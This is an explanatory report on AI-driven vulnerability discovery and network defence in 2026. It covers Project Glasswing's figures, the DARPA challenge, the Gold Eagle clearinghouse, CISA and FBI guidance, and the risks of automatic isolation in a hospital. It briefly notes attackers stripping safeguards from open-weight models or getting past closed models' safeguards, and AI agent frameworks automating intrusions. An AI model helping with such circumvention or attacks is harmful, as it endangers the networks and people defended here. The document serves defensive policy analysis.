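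The slow last steps matter because finders don't keep flaws secret indefinitely. By convention, they publish the details 90 days after discovery or, if a patch comes out sooner, about 45 days after the patch. If the manufacturer takes 14 days to pass on the maintainer's patch and the utility takes another 60 to install it, the pumps will remain vulnerable for about 29 days after the details become public.

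### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, the government's health research agency. Each team built a program that had to find and repair software flaws without human help. *SoK* (2026), a systematic analysis of the contest, describes it as the largest so far for fully autonomous systems of this kind.

For DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, the organisers planted flaws in real open-source software. They gave most weight to patching quickly and analysing bug reports well. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), seven systems searched 54 million lines of code in the final. Together they found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found 37% and patched 25%. Teams took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch. DARPA originally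 counted 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number, so some accounts give lower percentages.

Planting flaws lets the organisers count how many the systems missed, but planted flaws may not resemble the mistakes programmers really make. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in Java software and six in C. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* lists 11 patches for the Java flaws and none for the C flaws, although the systems had done about equally well in both languages on planted flaws. Six flaws are too few to prove much, but they are a reason not to expect the 68% to carry over to ordinary C code.

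DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. A successful task could be a patch, a proof that a flaw existed, or a correct assessment of a bug report, so $152 is not the average cost of a patch. The teams spent about $359,000 altogether on computing and AI models, or roughly $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws they patched. This overstates what one team would pay, because seven teams were searching the same code. A large bank or manufacturer could routinely pay even $8,300 per flaw.

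### Mythos and Project Glasswing

AI systems became far more productive at finding and repairing software flaws in 2026. On 7 April, Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders early access to a general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview. The founding participants included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic did not release the model to the public because the company lacked safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse.

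Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project, including some in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that many partners also used Mythos to write patches and check software before release.

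Separately, Anthropic has scanned open-source software with Mythos and other Claude models. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws the models produced | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Candidates the firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
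| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Flaws that maintainers patched | 629 |

About one reported flaw in eight had a patch, and users may not have installed the published patches. Roughly 28,000 candidate flaws had reached neither outside reviewers nor a maintainer. Of the flaws that had reached maintainers, 1,862 went through outside review first. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly, sometimes because maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings.

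The firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, so the models rarely report flaws that don't exist. However, the 94% includes flaws that somebody had already reported and some that maintainers will probably never fix. Anthropic also gives priority to the most severe findings, so the rate among the rest may differ.

The models are weaker at judging severity. By May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 reported flaws in open-source software that Mythos rated high or critical, and found that 91% were real but only 62% deserved that rating. A maintainer who relied on the model's ratings alone would overprioritise more than a third of these reports.

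In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches: maintainers were still early in the 90-day disclosure period, some had fixed flaws without announcing it, and many were overloaded. Serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down. The disclosure period explained less by November, because it had ended for all flaws reported before August.

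Companies have repaired their own code much faster than open-source projects have. Customers of Claude Security, a tool built on Anthropic's publicly available models, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to the fact that these companies were fixing their own software, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and a disclosure process. A better model could write a patch for a volunteer, but someone would still have to take responsibility for it.

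In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), published on Schneier on Security, the well-known security writer Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, calls something about the data "fishy" and criticises Anthropic for withholding details. The dashboard now partly addresses the complaint about withheld details. Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding it has reported or plans to report, then reveals the details when the disclosure period closes, so outsiders can check that they match the hash. Outsiders still can't tell from the dashboard whether a rival's model would have found the same flaws.

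Anthropic also corrected three of its totals downwards in November because many reported findings turned out to be duplicates (*About this dashboard*, 2026). It had reported the same flaw to maintainers more than once, despite having full control of its own records. Dozens of organisations scanning the same popular library will send duplicate reports far more often.

### Estimating how many flaws remain

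Outside a contest, nobody knows how many flaws a program contains, so the number found doesn't show how many are left. The overlap between two independent scans can be used to estimate it. Biologists count fish in a lake the same way, by marking and releasing one catch, then seeing how many marked fish are in a second.

Suppose one scanner finds 40 flaws in the controller's library and another finds 50, with 20 in common. The second scanner found 20 of the first scanner's 40, so it seems to catch about half of what is there. Its 50 discoveries should therefore be about half the total:

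> estimated total = (40 × 50) ÷ 20 = 100

The scanners have found 70 different flaws (40 + 50 − 20), which leaves about 30 undiscovered, so a maintainer might reasonably pay for another scan. If the scanners had found 38 flaws in common, the estimated total would be about 53, and they would already have found 52 of them.

The estimate assumes that the two scanners find flaws independently, but scanners built on similar models tend to find the same easy flaws and miss the same difficult ones. If the library contains another 100 flaws that neither scanner can detect, the formula still gives 100 when the real total is 200. The estimate is more reliable when the scanners work differently, for example if one is an AI model and the other tests the program with random input.

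The method also makes some duplicated scanning worthwhile. If a coordinator gives each participant a separate part of the code, nobody repeats another's work, but there is no overlap from which to estimate what everyone missed. The coordinator could assign a tenth of the code to two participants and use the overlap in their findings to estimate what was missed in the rest.

### Ranking a backlog with BOD 26-04

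Finding more flaws can make matters worse if repair does not keep up. Suppose 1,000 confirmed flaws arrive each week and maintainers patch 200. The backlog grows by 800 a week, or 41,600 a year. If AI doubles the number of discoveries and maintainers still patch 200, the backlog grows by 1,800 a week. If AI instead doubles the number of patches and discoveries stay at 1,000, it still grows by 600 a week.

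When maintainers receive more reports of flaws than they can handle, the order in which they patch them matters more than the length of the queue. Suppose they receive 1,000 reports a week and can patch 200, so the backlog grows by 800 a week whatever order they choose. If 50 of the 1,000 flaws are dangerous, maintainers who pick reports at random will patch about ten of those and leave 40 open each week. If they can identify the 50 and patch them first, they leave none open and still have time for 150 others.

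CISA imposed a version of this approach on civilian federal agencies on 10 June 2026. Its Binding Operational Directive 26-04 requires them to repair high-risk vulnerabilities quickly and lets them defer the rest. CISA (2026) lists four criteria:

- Exposure: whether people can reach the affected machine from the public internet.
- Known exploitation: whether the flaw is in CISA's catalogue of those that attackers already use.
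- Automation: whether an attacker could exploit the flaw by machine, without working on each target by hand.
- Technical impact: how much control an attacker would gain.

A flaw scores badly on all four if it lets anyone take over a department's public web server and criminals are already exploiting it automatically. The same flaw on an isolated test machine is much less urgent. The directive cuts the deadline for urgent fixes to three days, according to HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive*. In certain cases, agencies must also check whether an intruder got in before the patch was applied, since patching does not remove someone who is already inside.

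The directive covers installing patches, but a maintainer can use similar reasoning to decide which patches to write. The directive also affects some private companies indirectly, because FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, requires them to adopt matching rules by 7 December 2026.

Ranking has limits. A flaw that an AI model has just discovered has no history of attacks, so it can't yet be in CISA's catalogue, however dangerous it is. Maintainers can also misjudge flaws. If they overlook one in ten of the dangerous ones, about four a week will end up in the backlog, where nobody will be looking for them.

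### What Executive Order 14409 set up

By June the administration had evidence that software flaws were being found faster than they were being fixed. Trump's order of 2 June, as printed in the Federal Register, provided for a clearinghouse to coordinate repairs and for defenders to get early access to the models that find flaws. It also included measures to defend government networks.

Under section 2(d), the Treasury secretary had 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and infrastructure operators. The secretary had to consult the national cyber director, the NSA and CISA. The clearinghouse would prevent participants from scanning the same software unnecessarily, find and validate flaws, decide which repairs were most urgent, and help distribute patches.

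Section 2(e) gave the White House budget office 30 days to determine whether existing grant programmes had funds for applicants developing advanced AI tools to detect vulnerabilities. The section provided no new funding, and any grants would go towards detection, which AI had already made cheap. Anthropic's figures suggest that the same money would achieve more if it paid maintainers to review and release patches.

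Under Section 3, which covers new models, officials had 60 days to develop a classified test of what AI models can do in cyber operations and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that decision after consulting other officials. Keeping the test secret makes it harder for a developer to train a model to pass it and for a foreign government to learn which abilities worry American officials. But it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the threshold makes sense or whether officials apply it evenly.

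The same officials had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer could ask whether a model in development was likely to be covered, and could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it. The government and the developer would choose those partners together to strengthen critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when partners get access to a model, not when it is released to the public. Suppose a developer finishes a covered model on 1 March. Officials could examine it until 31 March, when a group of banks and makers of hospital software would get access. The developer would then choose when to release it publicly. Most of the repairs would happen between partner access and public release, but Trump set no minimum length for that period, so a developer could follow the framework exactly and still give defenders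 only a week.

Section 3(c) provides that nothing in section 3 authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new AI models. This reassured developers less than it might have, because it limits only powers under section 3 and the government evidently has others. In June the administration forced Anthropic to take Mythos and another model, Claude Fable 5, offline because of security worries, then relaxed the order some weeks later, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Anthropic described the measure as an export control directive.

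### How Gold Eagle works

The clearinghouse opened as Gold Eagle on 14 July 2026. The Treasury manages it with CISA and the Department of War. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute helped build the system that receives reports. Officials told reporters that Gold Eagle would also use advanced models, including Mythos, to look for flaws, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*.

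Officials have published only an outline of how it operates. If a bank's AI scan found the flaw in the pump controller's library, the report would probably travel like this:

1. The bank submits the flaw through VINCE, the disclosure platform that the institute hosts and CISA sponsors. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* allows anonymous reports.
2. Gold Eagle's software checks the report and looks for duplicates. If four other companies have reported the same mistake, the maintainer should hear about it once.
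3. If the report meets the requirements for coordinated disclosure, it opens a case in VINCE, as Jamison (2026), in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, explains. Analysts at the CERT Coordination Center, a long-established team at the institute, may then take it up with the maintainer.
4. Engineers from government and industry decide how urgent the case is and help with the repair.
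5. Software suppliers, infrastructure operators and federal agencies receive the validated information and the patch.

Gold Eagle thus covers every step up to distribution. The utility still has to install the update itself.

Few results have been published. The White House (2026) announced that the clearinghouse had begun to receive and prioritise vulnerabilities "at a speed and scale never seen before", but gave no figures for reports, patches or days saved. A month later, Cybersecurity Dive reported that it was still unclear how much value the programme would create.

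### Experts' doubts and officials' answers

The private sector was already building similar services when Gold Eagle opened. The Linux Foundation had started Akrites to coordinate disclosure, the security company Chainguard had Athena to organise findings, and IBM and Red Hat had Lightwell, which sells fixes. Alex Stamos, security chief at Corridor, told Cybersecurity Dive that the government did not need to step in. California announced its own AI cyber defence programme in August, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*.

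CISA answers that Gold Eagle supplements private efforts rather than replacing them. That is reasonable as long as the services recognise one another's cases. Otherwise, an overworked maintainer could receive reports of the same flaw from four coordinators, each believing it had removed the duplicates. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, hopes the services will agree on who tells whom, and in what order.

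Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards for handling vulnerability reports, thinks the clearinghouse can prevent less duplicate scanning than officials suggest. In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, she points out that the clearinghouse can coordinate only its own participants, while researchers elsewhere will keep scanning what they like. A more modest aim would be to stop federal agencies from duplicating one another's scans, which seems achievable because they all answer to the president.

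Moussouris also objects to a single national ranking of flaws. A hospital, a bank and a federal agency may need to patch in different orders, and at least two of the four criteria in CISA's directive depend on the organisation. Central ranking can still help, because Gold Eagle could supply the facts that are the same everywhere, such as whether an attack can run automatically, and each organisation could add what it knows about its own exposure.

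Trust is a harder problem, because the Treasury has little experience of coordinating responses to vulnerabilities and few relationships with the people who find them. It has a role partly because large banks were among the first to use Mythos. CISA has the experience and relationships, and is helping to run the clearinghouse, but it has lost so many staff that its involvement only partly resolves the problem. Stamos would rather restore CISA's staff and partnerships than build something new.

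Companies also worry about the consequences of reporting a flaw they cannot yet fix. Shane Barney, a former security chief at the US immigration service, wants clearer legal protection for those that report flaws, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*. Officials rely on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which is due to expire in December. A senior official told The Record that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without it.

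Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) describes AI-generated reports as a much bigger problem for open-source projects than for companies like Microsoft or Google, because the projects depend on a few volunteer maintainers. The cURL project, which makes a very widely used data transfer tool, stopped accepting reports through the bug bounty service HackerOne.

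Officials promise open-source maintainers their "full support", and Gold Eagle's filtering could spare them many false or repeated reports. Lorenc considers the worry about false reports somewhat dated, because organisations have become much better at identifying real flaws. Anthropic's 94% confirmation rate supports this. But true reports also take time to deal with, so better filtering does little to help a maintainer who has 50 genuine flaws to fix and one free evening a week.

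The clearinghouse could develop its own backlog. Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that the CERT Coordination Center lacks the money for enough analysts, so reports could wait for weeks or months. The Software Engineering Institute plans to use automation and AI to analyse and rank reports before they reach the analysts. Someone will still have to contact the maintainer, agree on a disclosure date and persuade a reluctant supplier to act.

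A central store of unpatched flaws would be a valuable target for a foreign intelligence service. Moussouris calls it a "bug jackpot", because one break-in could yield as much as a thousand separate ones. Officials told reporters in July that they were creating a way to share details of vulnerabilities without leaks.

Some maintainers think secrecy now protects very little. In May, a contributor to a security mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) suggested treating any flaws found with a language model as trivial for others to find, and no longer keeping them secret during repair. Maintainers of the Linux kernel and of several programs that run the internet's address system had reached similar views.

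If they are right, a thief would gain less from the store than Moussouris fears, but still a lot, because Gold Eagle would already have checked and ranked thousands of candidates, which takes the most effort. Gold Eagle could reduce the danger by keeping only what it needs to match duplicates, leaving the full instructions for reproducing each flaw with the maintainer, and deleting its copy once the patch is out.

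The most persuasive argument for Gold Eagle is that it could help operators who don't know what software they depend on. In 2021, hackers exploited a flaw in Log4j, an open-source logging library built into many commercial products, and finding every affected product took months. A federal clearinghouse could tell a small utility that its pump controllers contain the faulty library and explain what to do if it can't install the patch yet. Lorenc and Moussouris both see value in that role despite their doubts.

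### How long the defenders' head start lasts

Early access helps defenders only until attackers can use a model of similar ability. Open-weight models set the firmest limit on that period, because anyone can download them, run them and remove their safeguards. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight model in cyber, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier (Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

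In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had measured a gap of four to seven months between leading open-weight models and the frontier in cyber capability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025 (AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). In December it found that another Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, performed about as well in simulated attacks as Anthropic's Mythos 5. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights had become public in November, five months after Mythos 5 appeared (AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

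The gap sets a rough deadline for fixing each flaw. If a new closed model finds the mistake in the pump controller's library, attackers with an open-weight model may be able to find it about 200 days later. In the earlier example, the remaining steps, from confirming the flaw to installing the fix, took 88 days with AI's help. That leaves the utility about 110 days to spare if the report is reviewed immediately, but a report that sat for four months among thousands of unreviewed candidates would miss the deadline.

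Publishing a patch considerably shortens the time defenders have to protect their systems, because attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Firefox. GLM-5.3 turned fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each.

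The 200-day estimate is then irrelevant to the utility, which needs 74 days to update its controllers after the maintainer releases a patch. It needs protection that doesn't depend on the patch, such as blocking outside traffic to the controllers until it can update them. Anthropic similarly advises defenders to combine faster patching with measures such as secure default settings and extra login checks.

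Defenders' head start could be shorter than Epoch AI's estimate suggests, even if attackers have no patch to study. Attackers may get past the safeguards on a closed model, or a rival company may release an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models in Mythos's class within six to 12 months.

Defenders may keep some advantage after that, because they can move on to newer models while attackers catch up with the old ones. A company can also scan the private source code of its own products, which outsiders normally can't see. If it repairs a flaw before release, attackers can't exploit that flaw later, even with newer models.

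A run of critical disclosures in October led people to speak of "Black October", and the security staff who respond to such flaws were under strain. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, took the strain as a sign that the system was working, because more people were trying to patch the internet. The number of disclosures alone doesn't show whether defenders are winning, since it would rise with either a successful search for flaws or a wave of attacks.

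Six or seven months is probably enough for a company like Mozilla, which has paid engineers, controls its own code and can send updates straight to users. It looks too short for a software library maintained by two volunteers, or for a controller that a utility updates once a year. Faster scanning would not help the volunteers or the utility much. The volunteers need paid help with repairs, and the utility needs a spare controller so it can update one while the other runs the pumps.

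## Using AI to defend networks during an attack

If a utility needs two months to install a patch, an intruder may get in before it finishes. Its staff then have to detect the intruder and shut them out, often against software that works faster than they do. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks*, an alert dated 30 November 2026, concerns software that uses AI agents to automate stages of a cyberattack. By November, CISA had responded to numerous incidents involving such software at civilian federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure.

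CISA would not say how many federal agencies attackers had breached this way, according to *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026). The departments of Defense, Justice and Agriculture were among many that disclosed breaches that autumn, but a disclosure does not show that the attackers used AI. *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) links the frameworks to breaches at the CIA, the Treasury and the College Board, a non-profit that runs university entrance exams.

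The frameworks let attackers try more targets, and more routes into each, in less time. They do not give attackers new techniques or new kinds of flaw to exploit, according to CISA. In some Canadian cases, attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access to its cloud systems in under three hours, Greig reports. If an attack like this on a hospital began at 2 a.m. and the IT staff arrived at eight, the attackers would have had administrator access for about three hours before anyone looked.

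Other governments gave similar warnings within days of CISA's. Otto reports that Switzerland confirmed its first intrusions aided by an AI agent, and that Italy's cyber agency saw agents compromise large numbers of systems within hours. Canada's government said it might take some public web pages and services offline while it patched them, a defence that doesn't require AI.

### CISA's advice and the FBI's Countershift campaign

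Most of CISA's advice is familiar, as expected if the techniques haven't changed. To reduce exposure, it advises organisations to take systems off the public internet where they can, patch the riskiest flaws first, and adopt phishing-resistant login checks. It also advises them to give each account only the permissions it needs and divide their networks into segments. If a hospital keeps its scanners and office computers on separate segments, an intruder who controls an office computer must still cross a boundary to reach a scanner, which gives staff more time to respond.

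CISA recommends copying logs to a separate, protected system so that defenders can still detect an intruder who takes control of a server and deletes its logs. Automated intrusions may also show up as sudden bursts of activity, security tools that stop working, or outgoing traffic that is unusual for the machine. For example, defenders should investigate if a records server that has sent two gigabytes a night for a year suddenly sends 40.

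For the response stage, CISA wants organisations to rehearse plans for these intrusions and practise collecting evidence quickly. It also wants them to name who may carry out containment steps that managers have already approved and engineers have tested.

The FBI launched its Countershift campaign on the date of CISA's alert. The campaign runs for 90 days, until 1 March 2027, and involves all 55 of the bureau's field offices, according to *FBI Countershift runs 90 days across all 55 field offices* (Constantin, 2026). Any organisation can join, from a large bank to a county police department. *As Threats Evolve, FBI Helps Operators Keep Pace* (gHale, 2026) lists the six defensive steps that the FBI matches with six changes in the threat.

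| Change in the threat | The FBI's advice |
|---|---|
| Automated tools speed up break-ins | Decide in advance who can act, check that protection reached every affected system, and end attackers' access to stolen accounts |
| Attackers steal passwords and keys built into software | Know what each key opens and how to cancel it |
| Attackers hide malicious code in trusted companies' updates | Check updates before installing them, and be ready to remove a bad one |
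| Organisations connect AI tools faster than they secure them | Use AI for defence, but limit its actions and have a person approve important decisions |
| Impostors pose as job applicants, employees or suppliers | Confirm people's identity before giving them access |
| An attack or outage disables the systems needed for recovery | Plan how to keep essential services running, and check systems before bringing them back |

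Network defences can't easily act at machine speed if they must wait for a person's approval, so the FBI's approach is to have people make most of the decisions beforehand. Its guide to the first step recommends starting with narrow, reversible automatic protections and setting a time to review each one. For some industrial and safety systems, the FBI considers a restricted mode, such as admitting only known users, safer than a complete shutdown.

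The guide also covers a mistake that hospital staff could easily make under pressure, which is disabling a stolen account without logging the intruder out. Someone who is already logged in may stay logged in after the account is blocked. The FBI suggests testing this on a practice account.

### What AI does in a security operations centre

A security operations centre is the team that watches an organisation's network. Its tools record logins, file changes and connections, and raise an alert when something looks wrong. At the hospital, AI could help with four parts of the work.

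- **Sorting alerts.** At 02:10 a nurse's account logs in from an unfamiliar place. The nurse may simply be on holiday, so the AI tool places the alert halfway down the list.
- **Correlating logs.** Four minutes later, the same account opens 300 patient files, and a security tool on the records server stops working. Each event has innocent explanations, but the combination is rare. The AI tool joins the three records and moves the case to the top.
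- **Hunting for intruders.** An analyst asks which other accounts have used the same internet address this month. The AI tool writes the database searches and finds a second account, which had set off no alert.
- **Isolating machines.** The AI tool ends the account's open sessions and disconnects the computer it was using, without waiting for the analyst.

A bad ranking or a poor search wastes an analyst's time or leaves an intruder undiscovered. Isolating a system by mistake also stops somebody's work, so the decision to isolate needs much stronger evidence.

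Federal agencies want AI for most of these jobs. At a March meeting, the White House promoted it for faster detection, prediction and targeted response (*Readout of the White House Convening on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The FBI's cyber strategy, which CyberScoop quotes, includes using AI to sort large datasets, analyse malicious software and decide which victims to notify first. Brett Leatherman, head of the FBI's cyber division, says it cannot expand its defensive work without AI while skilled staff are scarce (GovCIO Media, *FBI scales defensive AI to strengthen cybersecurity operations*). He describes AI as amplifying the workforce, not replacing it.

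### Measured results

Researchers have better evidence on how analysts use AI than on whether it keeps intruders out. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at a working security operations centre sent to a language model over ten months. The analysts mostly used it to interpret technical records, such as unfamiliar commands, and to improve their writing. They rarely asked it for a verdict and made the important decisions themselves. That is a sensible way to use a fallible tool, but the study did not measure whether the analysts caught more intruders.

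Vendors report larger benefits. In a 2025 Cloud Security Alliance study of 148 analysts, those with an AI assistant finished investigations 45% to 61% faster and were 22% to 29% more accurate. Dropzone AI, which sells the assistant, commissioned the study, and the analysts worked on prepared cases. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* found that organisations making extensive use of security AI and automation identified and contained breaches 80 days sooner on average. IBM also sells such tools. Its comparison does not isolate the effect of AI, because organisations that can afford a lot of AI can probably afford more analysts too.

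*ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025), by Microsoft researchers, tested whether AI agents could investigate cyberattacks by themselves. The agents searched the logs of simulated attacks to answer questions about what had happened. The best model in the original study scored 0.37 out of 1, and within months GPT-5 scored 0.56. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these scores are a poor guide to what agents can do now.

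A more useful trial would give the tools to some hospitals but not to similar ones, then count the intrusions in each group that spread beyond the first machine.

### Ten million events and 10,000 false alarms

Suppose a hospital's network produces 10 million events a day, 100 of them malicious. An AI detector that catches 99% of the malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones would raise 99 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones a day, so only about one alert in 100 would be real.

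The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson explained this problem for intrusion detection in 1999. The detector multiplies the odds that an event is malicious by its detection rate divided by its false-alarm rate:

> odds after an alert = (1 ÷ 99,999) × (0.99 ÷ 0.001) ≈ 1 to 101

An event that triggers an alert is 990 times more likely to be malicious than it was before the alert, but malicious events are so rare that it is still probably harmless. The hospital would need more than 100 analysts working eight-hour shifts every day to spend five minutes on each alert.

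Perfect detection would add only one true alert a day, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would remove 9,000 false ones, so a buyer should care much more about the false-alarm rate. The detector does not need to catch every malicious event, because many may come from the same intruder. If an intrusion produces 20 events and the detector has an independent 50% chance of catching each, it will miss all of them in about one in a million intrusions. In practice the chances are not independent, since an intruder who evades the detector once may keep doing so, but the hospital can still accept a somewhat lower detection rate in exchange for far fewer false alarms.

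### What automatic isolation would do to the hospital

Suppose 4,000 of the hospital's 5,000 connected machines are office computers and 1,000 are clinical machines, such as scanners and laboratory analysers. The detector isolates a machine after every alert. If the alerts are spread evenly, about 400 machines go offline in the first hour. Unless staff reconnected them, about 4,300 would be offline by midnight. Nurses would work on paper and ambulances would go to other hospitals, much as they would after a successful ransomware attack.

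In practice, false alarms tend to come repeatedly from the same machines, so the hospital would probably lose fewer machines. But a server that hundreds of staff use also produces many events, and isolating it could stop work across the building.

A second check can remove most false alerts while keeping most true ones. For example, a check whose errors are independent of the detector's might pass 95% of true alerts and only 1% of false ones.

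| Rule | True alerts acted on | False alerts acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate after every alert | 99 | 10,000 |
| Isolate only if a second check agrees | 94 | 100 |
| Do the same, but only for office computers | 75 | 80 |

With the second check, nearly half the isolations are justified, but five more malicious events are missed. If the check is a similar AI model reading the same logs, it may repeat the detector's mistakes. If it passed 20% of the false alerts, the hospital would still have 2,000 needless isolations a day. A better check would use different evidence, such as the nurse's reply to a phone message about whether they had just logged in.

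The hospital could also wait to isolate a machine until it has triggered three alerts in the same ten-minute period. If false alarms came at random, they would meet this threshold about once every three days across all 5,000 machines. The rule suits attacks that produce bursts of activity, one of the signs CISA describes. It would miss an intruder who acted once an hour, and a faulty software update could set off dozens of false alarms on every machine at once.

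Limiting what the AI tool may do protects the hospital when all these checks fail. In the table's last row, the tool isolates office computers by itself but sends alerts about clinical machines to a person. Reviewing about 39 of these alerts a day, at 15 minutes each, would take about ten hours. If an analyst cleared each mistaken office isolation within half an hour, the hospital would lose about 40 hours of desk work a day, which would be a nuisance but wouldn't cause any patient to miss a scan.

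The hospital could also cap automatic isolations at 20 machines an hour. A faulty update could then cut off no more than 20 machines before a person had to step in. But the same limit would apply if an attacker were taking over 200 machines, leaving most of them connected. Reaching the cap should therefore trigger an urgent call to someone with authority to lift it.

### Executive Order 14409 and the November effort

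Trump's June order, as printed in the Federal Register, gave officials until 2 July to act on three groups of networks. Section 2(a) required the Committee on National Security Systems to prioritise the defence of military and intelligence networks, and section 2(b) gave the Secretary of War the same task for the Department of War's systems. Neither section specifies which measures to take.

Section 2(c) directed the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, to issue binding directives and other guidance to speed up the defence of civilian federal networks, create or expand federal services that enhance AI-enabled defensive tools, and make cybersecurity tools easier to obtain. The intended users of those tools include state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. These users could also get access, "where appropriate", to covered frontier models,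 which are those with advanced cyber abilities.

CISA's binding directives apply only to civilian federal agencies, so CISA cannot use them to give a rural hospital an analyst or make a software company cut its prices. The order also depends on funding from Congress. Access to a powerful model does little by itself, because a hospital with two IT staff may have nobody free to connect the model to its logs, let alone answer its alerts at night.

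In late November, the White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026) announced another push, whose stated purpose is to "modernize federal systems, strengthen our defenses, and protect America's critical infrastructure". It followed a string of attacks on military and government agencies, according to Sanders's *FBI launches new plan to protect Americans from cyberattacks* (2026). Federal networks clearly needed the attention, but small operators will judge the effort by how much help they get.

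### Who can afford to run these tools

Keeping one analyst on duty day and night takes about five people, allowing for leave and sickness. If each costs $120,000 a year, the organisation spends $600,000 a year before buying any software. A large bank could easily afford that, but a small-town water utility might have to choose between the analysts and replacing its pipes.

Fifty utilities could share a monitoring centre, with two analysts always on duty, for $24,000 per utility. In *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026), two security company executives, Louis Eichenbaum of ColorTokens and Harry Thomas of Frenos, call for federal money for this kind of shared monitoring. They also want regional teams to help smaller operators respond. Their industry would benefit from the spending, but the cost per utility supports their case for shared monitoring.

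Shared monitoring has two weaknesses. First, as Thomas points out, whoever gets the alert at 2 a.m. has to know what they can disconnect without interrupting the water supply, and an analyst 300 miles away won't know. Each utility would have to list beforehand what can be safely disconnected and keep the list up to date. Second, automated attacks can hit many targets at once, so all 50 utilities might need the same two analysts on the same night. The centre would then need some automatic protections and extra staff it could call in.

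The government is trying a cheaper approach. In October the Office of the National Cyber Director launched Project Lifeline 250, in which companies including Microsoft and Cisco provide free services to rural hospitals in South Carolina. Starks (2026), in *National cyber director rolls out latest pilot in South Carolina*, reports that the project also replaces risky old devices and supplies physical backup devices, so that a hospital can still provide critical care after an attack. The backup devices may be the most valuable part, because they help even when every detector has failed.

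The pilot and a similar one for water utilities in Texas each last six months, and the office has not said what happens afterwards. A hospital that comes to rely on free monitoring may then have to pay for it or go without. *Pentagon CIO replaces White House cyber director Sean Cairncross in major shakeup* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Cairncross, who launched the project, has also left the post. Before the pilots end, the office could at least publish how many intrusions the participants detected, how long they took to contain them, and what the services would have cost.

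CISA offers infrastructure operators free scans of their internet-facing systems, which suits those with no security staff. It also planned to prioritize hiring state coordinators and regional advisers, according to IT Brew's *CISA to prioritize new hires in 2026* (2025). Small operators need these local advisers to help turn general advice into a list of which cables to disconnect.

John Strand, owner of the security company Black Hills Information Security, considers Countershift's recommendations solid but wants money for towns that can't carry them out: "It would be better to see money behind it" (*Examining FBI's New "Countershift" Cyber Resilience Initiative*, The IT Nerd, 2026). Some of the advice, such as deciding who may disconnect which systems, takes only staff time. Night cover and new equipment are far more expensive, and a 90-day campaign doesn't pay for them.

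### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

Attackers seem to have gained more from AI than defenders so far. Greig reports that security firms that respond to breaches told Reuters they had seen 30% to 100% more breaches over the past month than a year earlier. Claudia Plattner, who heads Germany's cybersecurity agency, fears an "avalanche" of attacks if autonomous attacks become cheap. Roy Katmor, chief executive of the security company Orchid Security, argues in Zurier's article that defenders who still control access at human speed are bound to be at a disadvantage.

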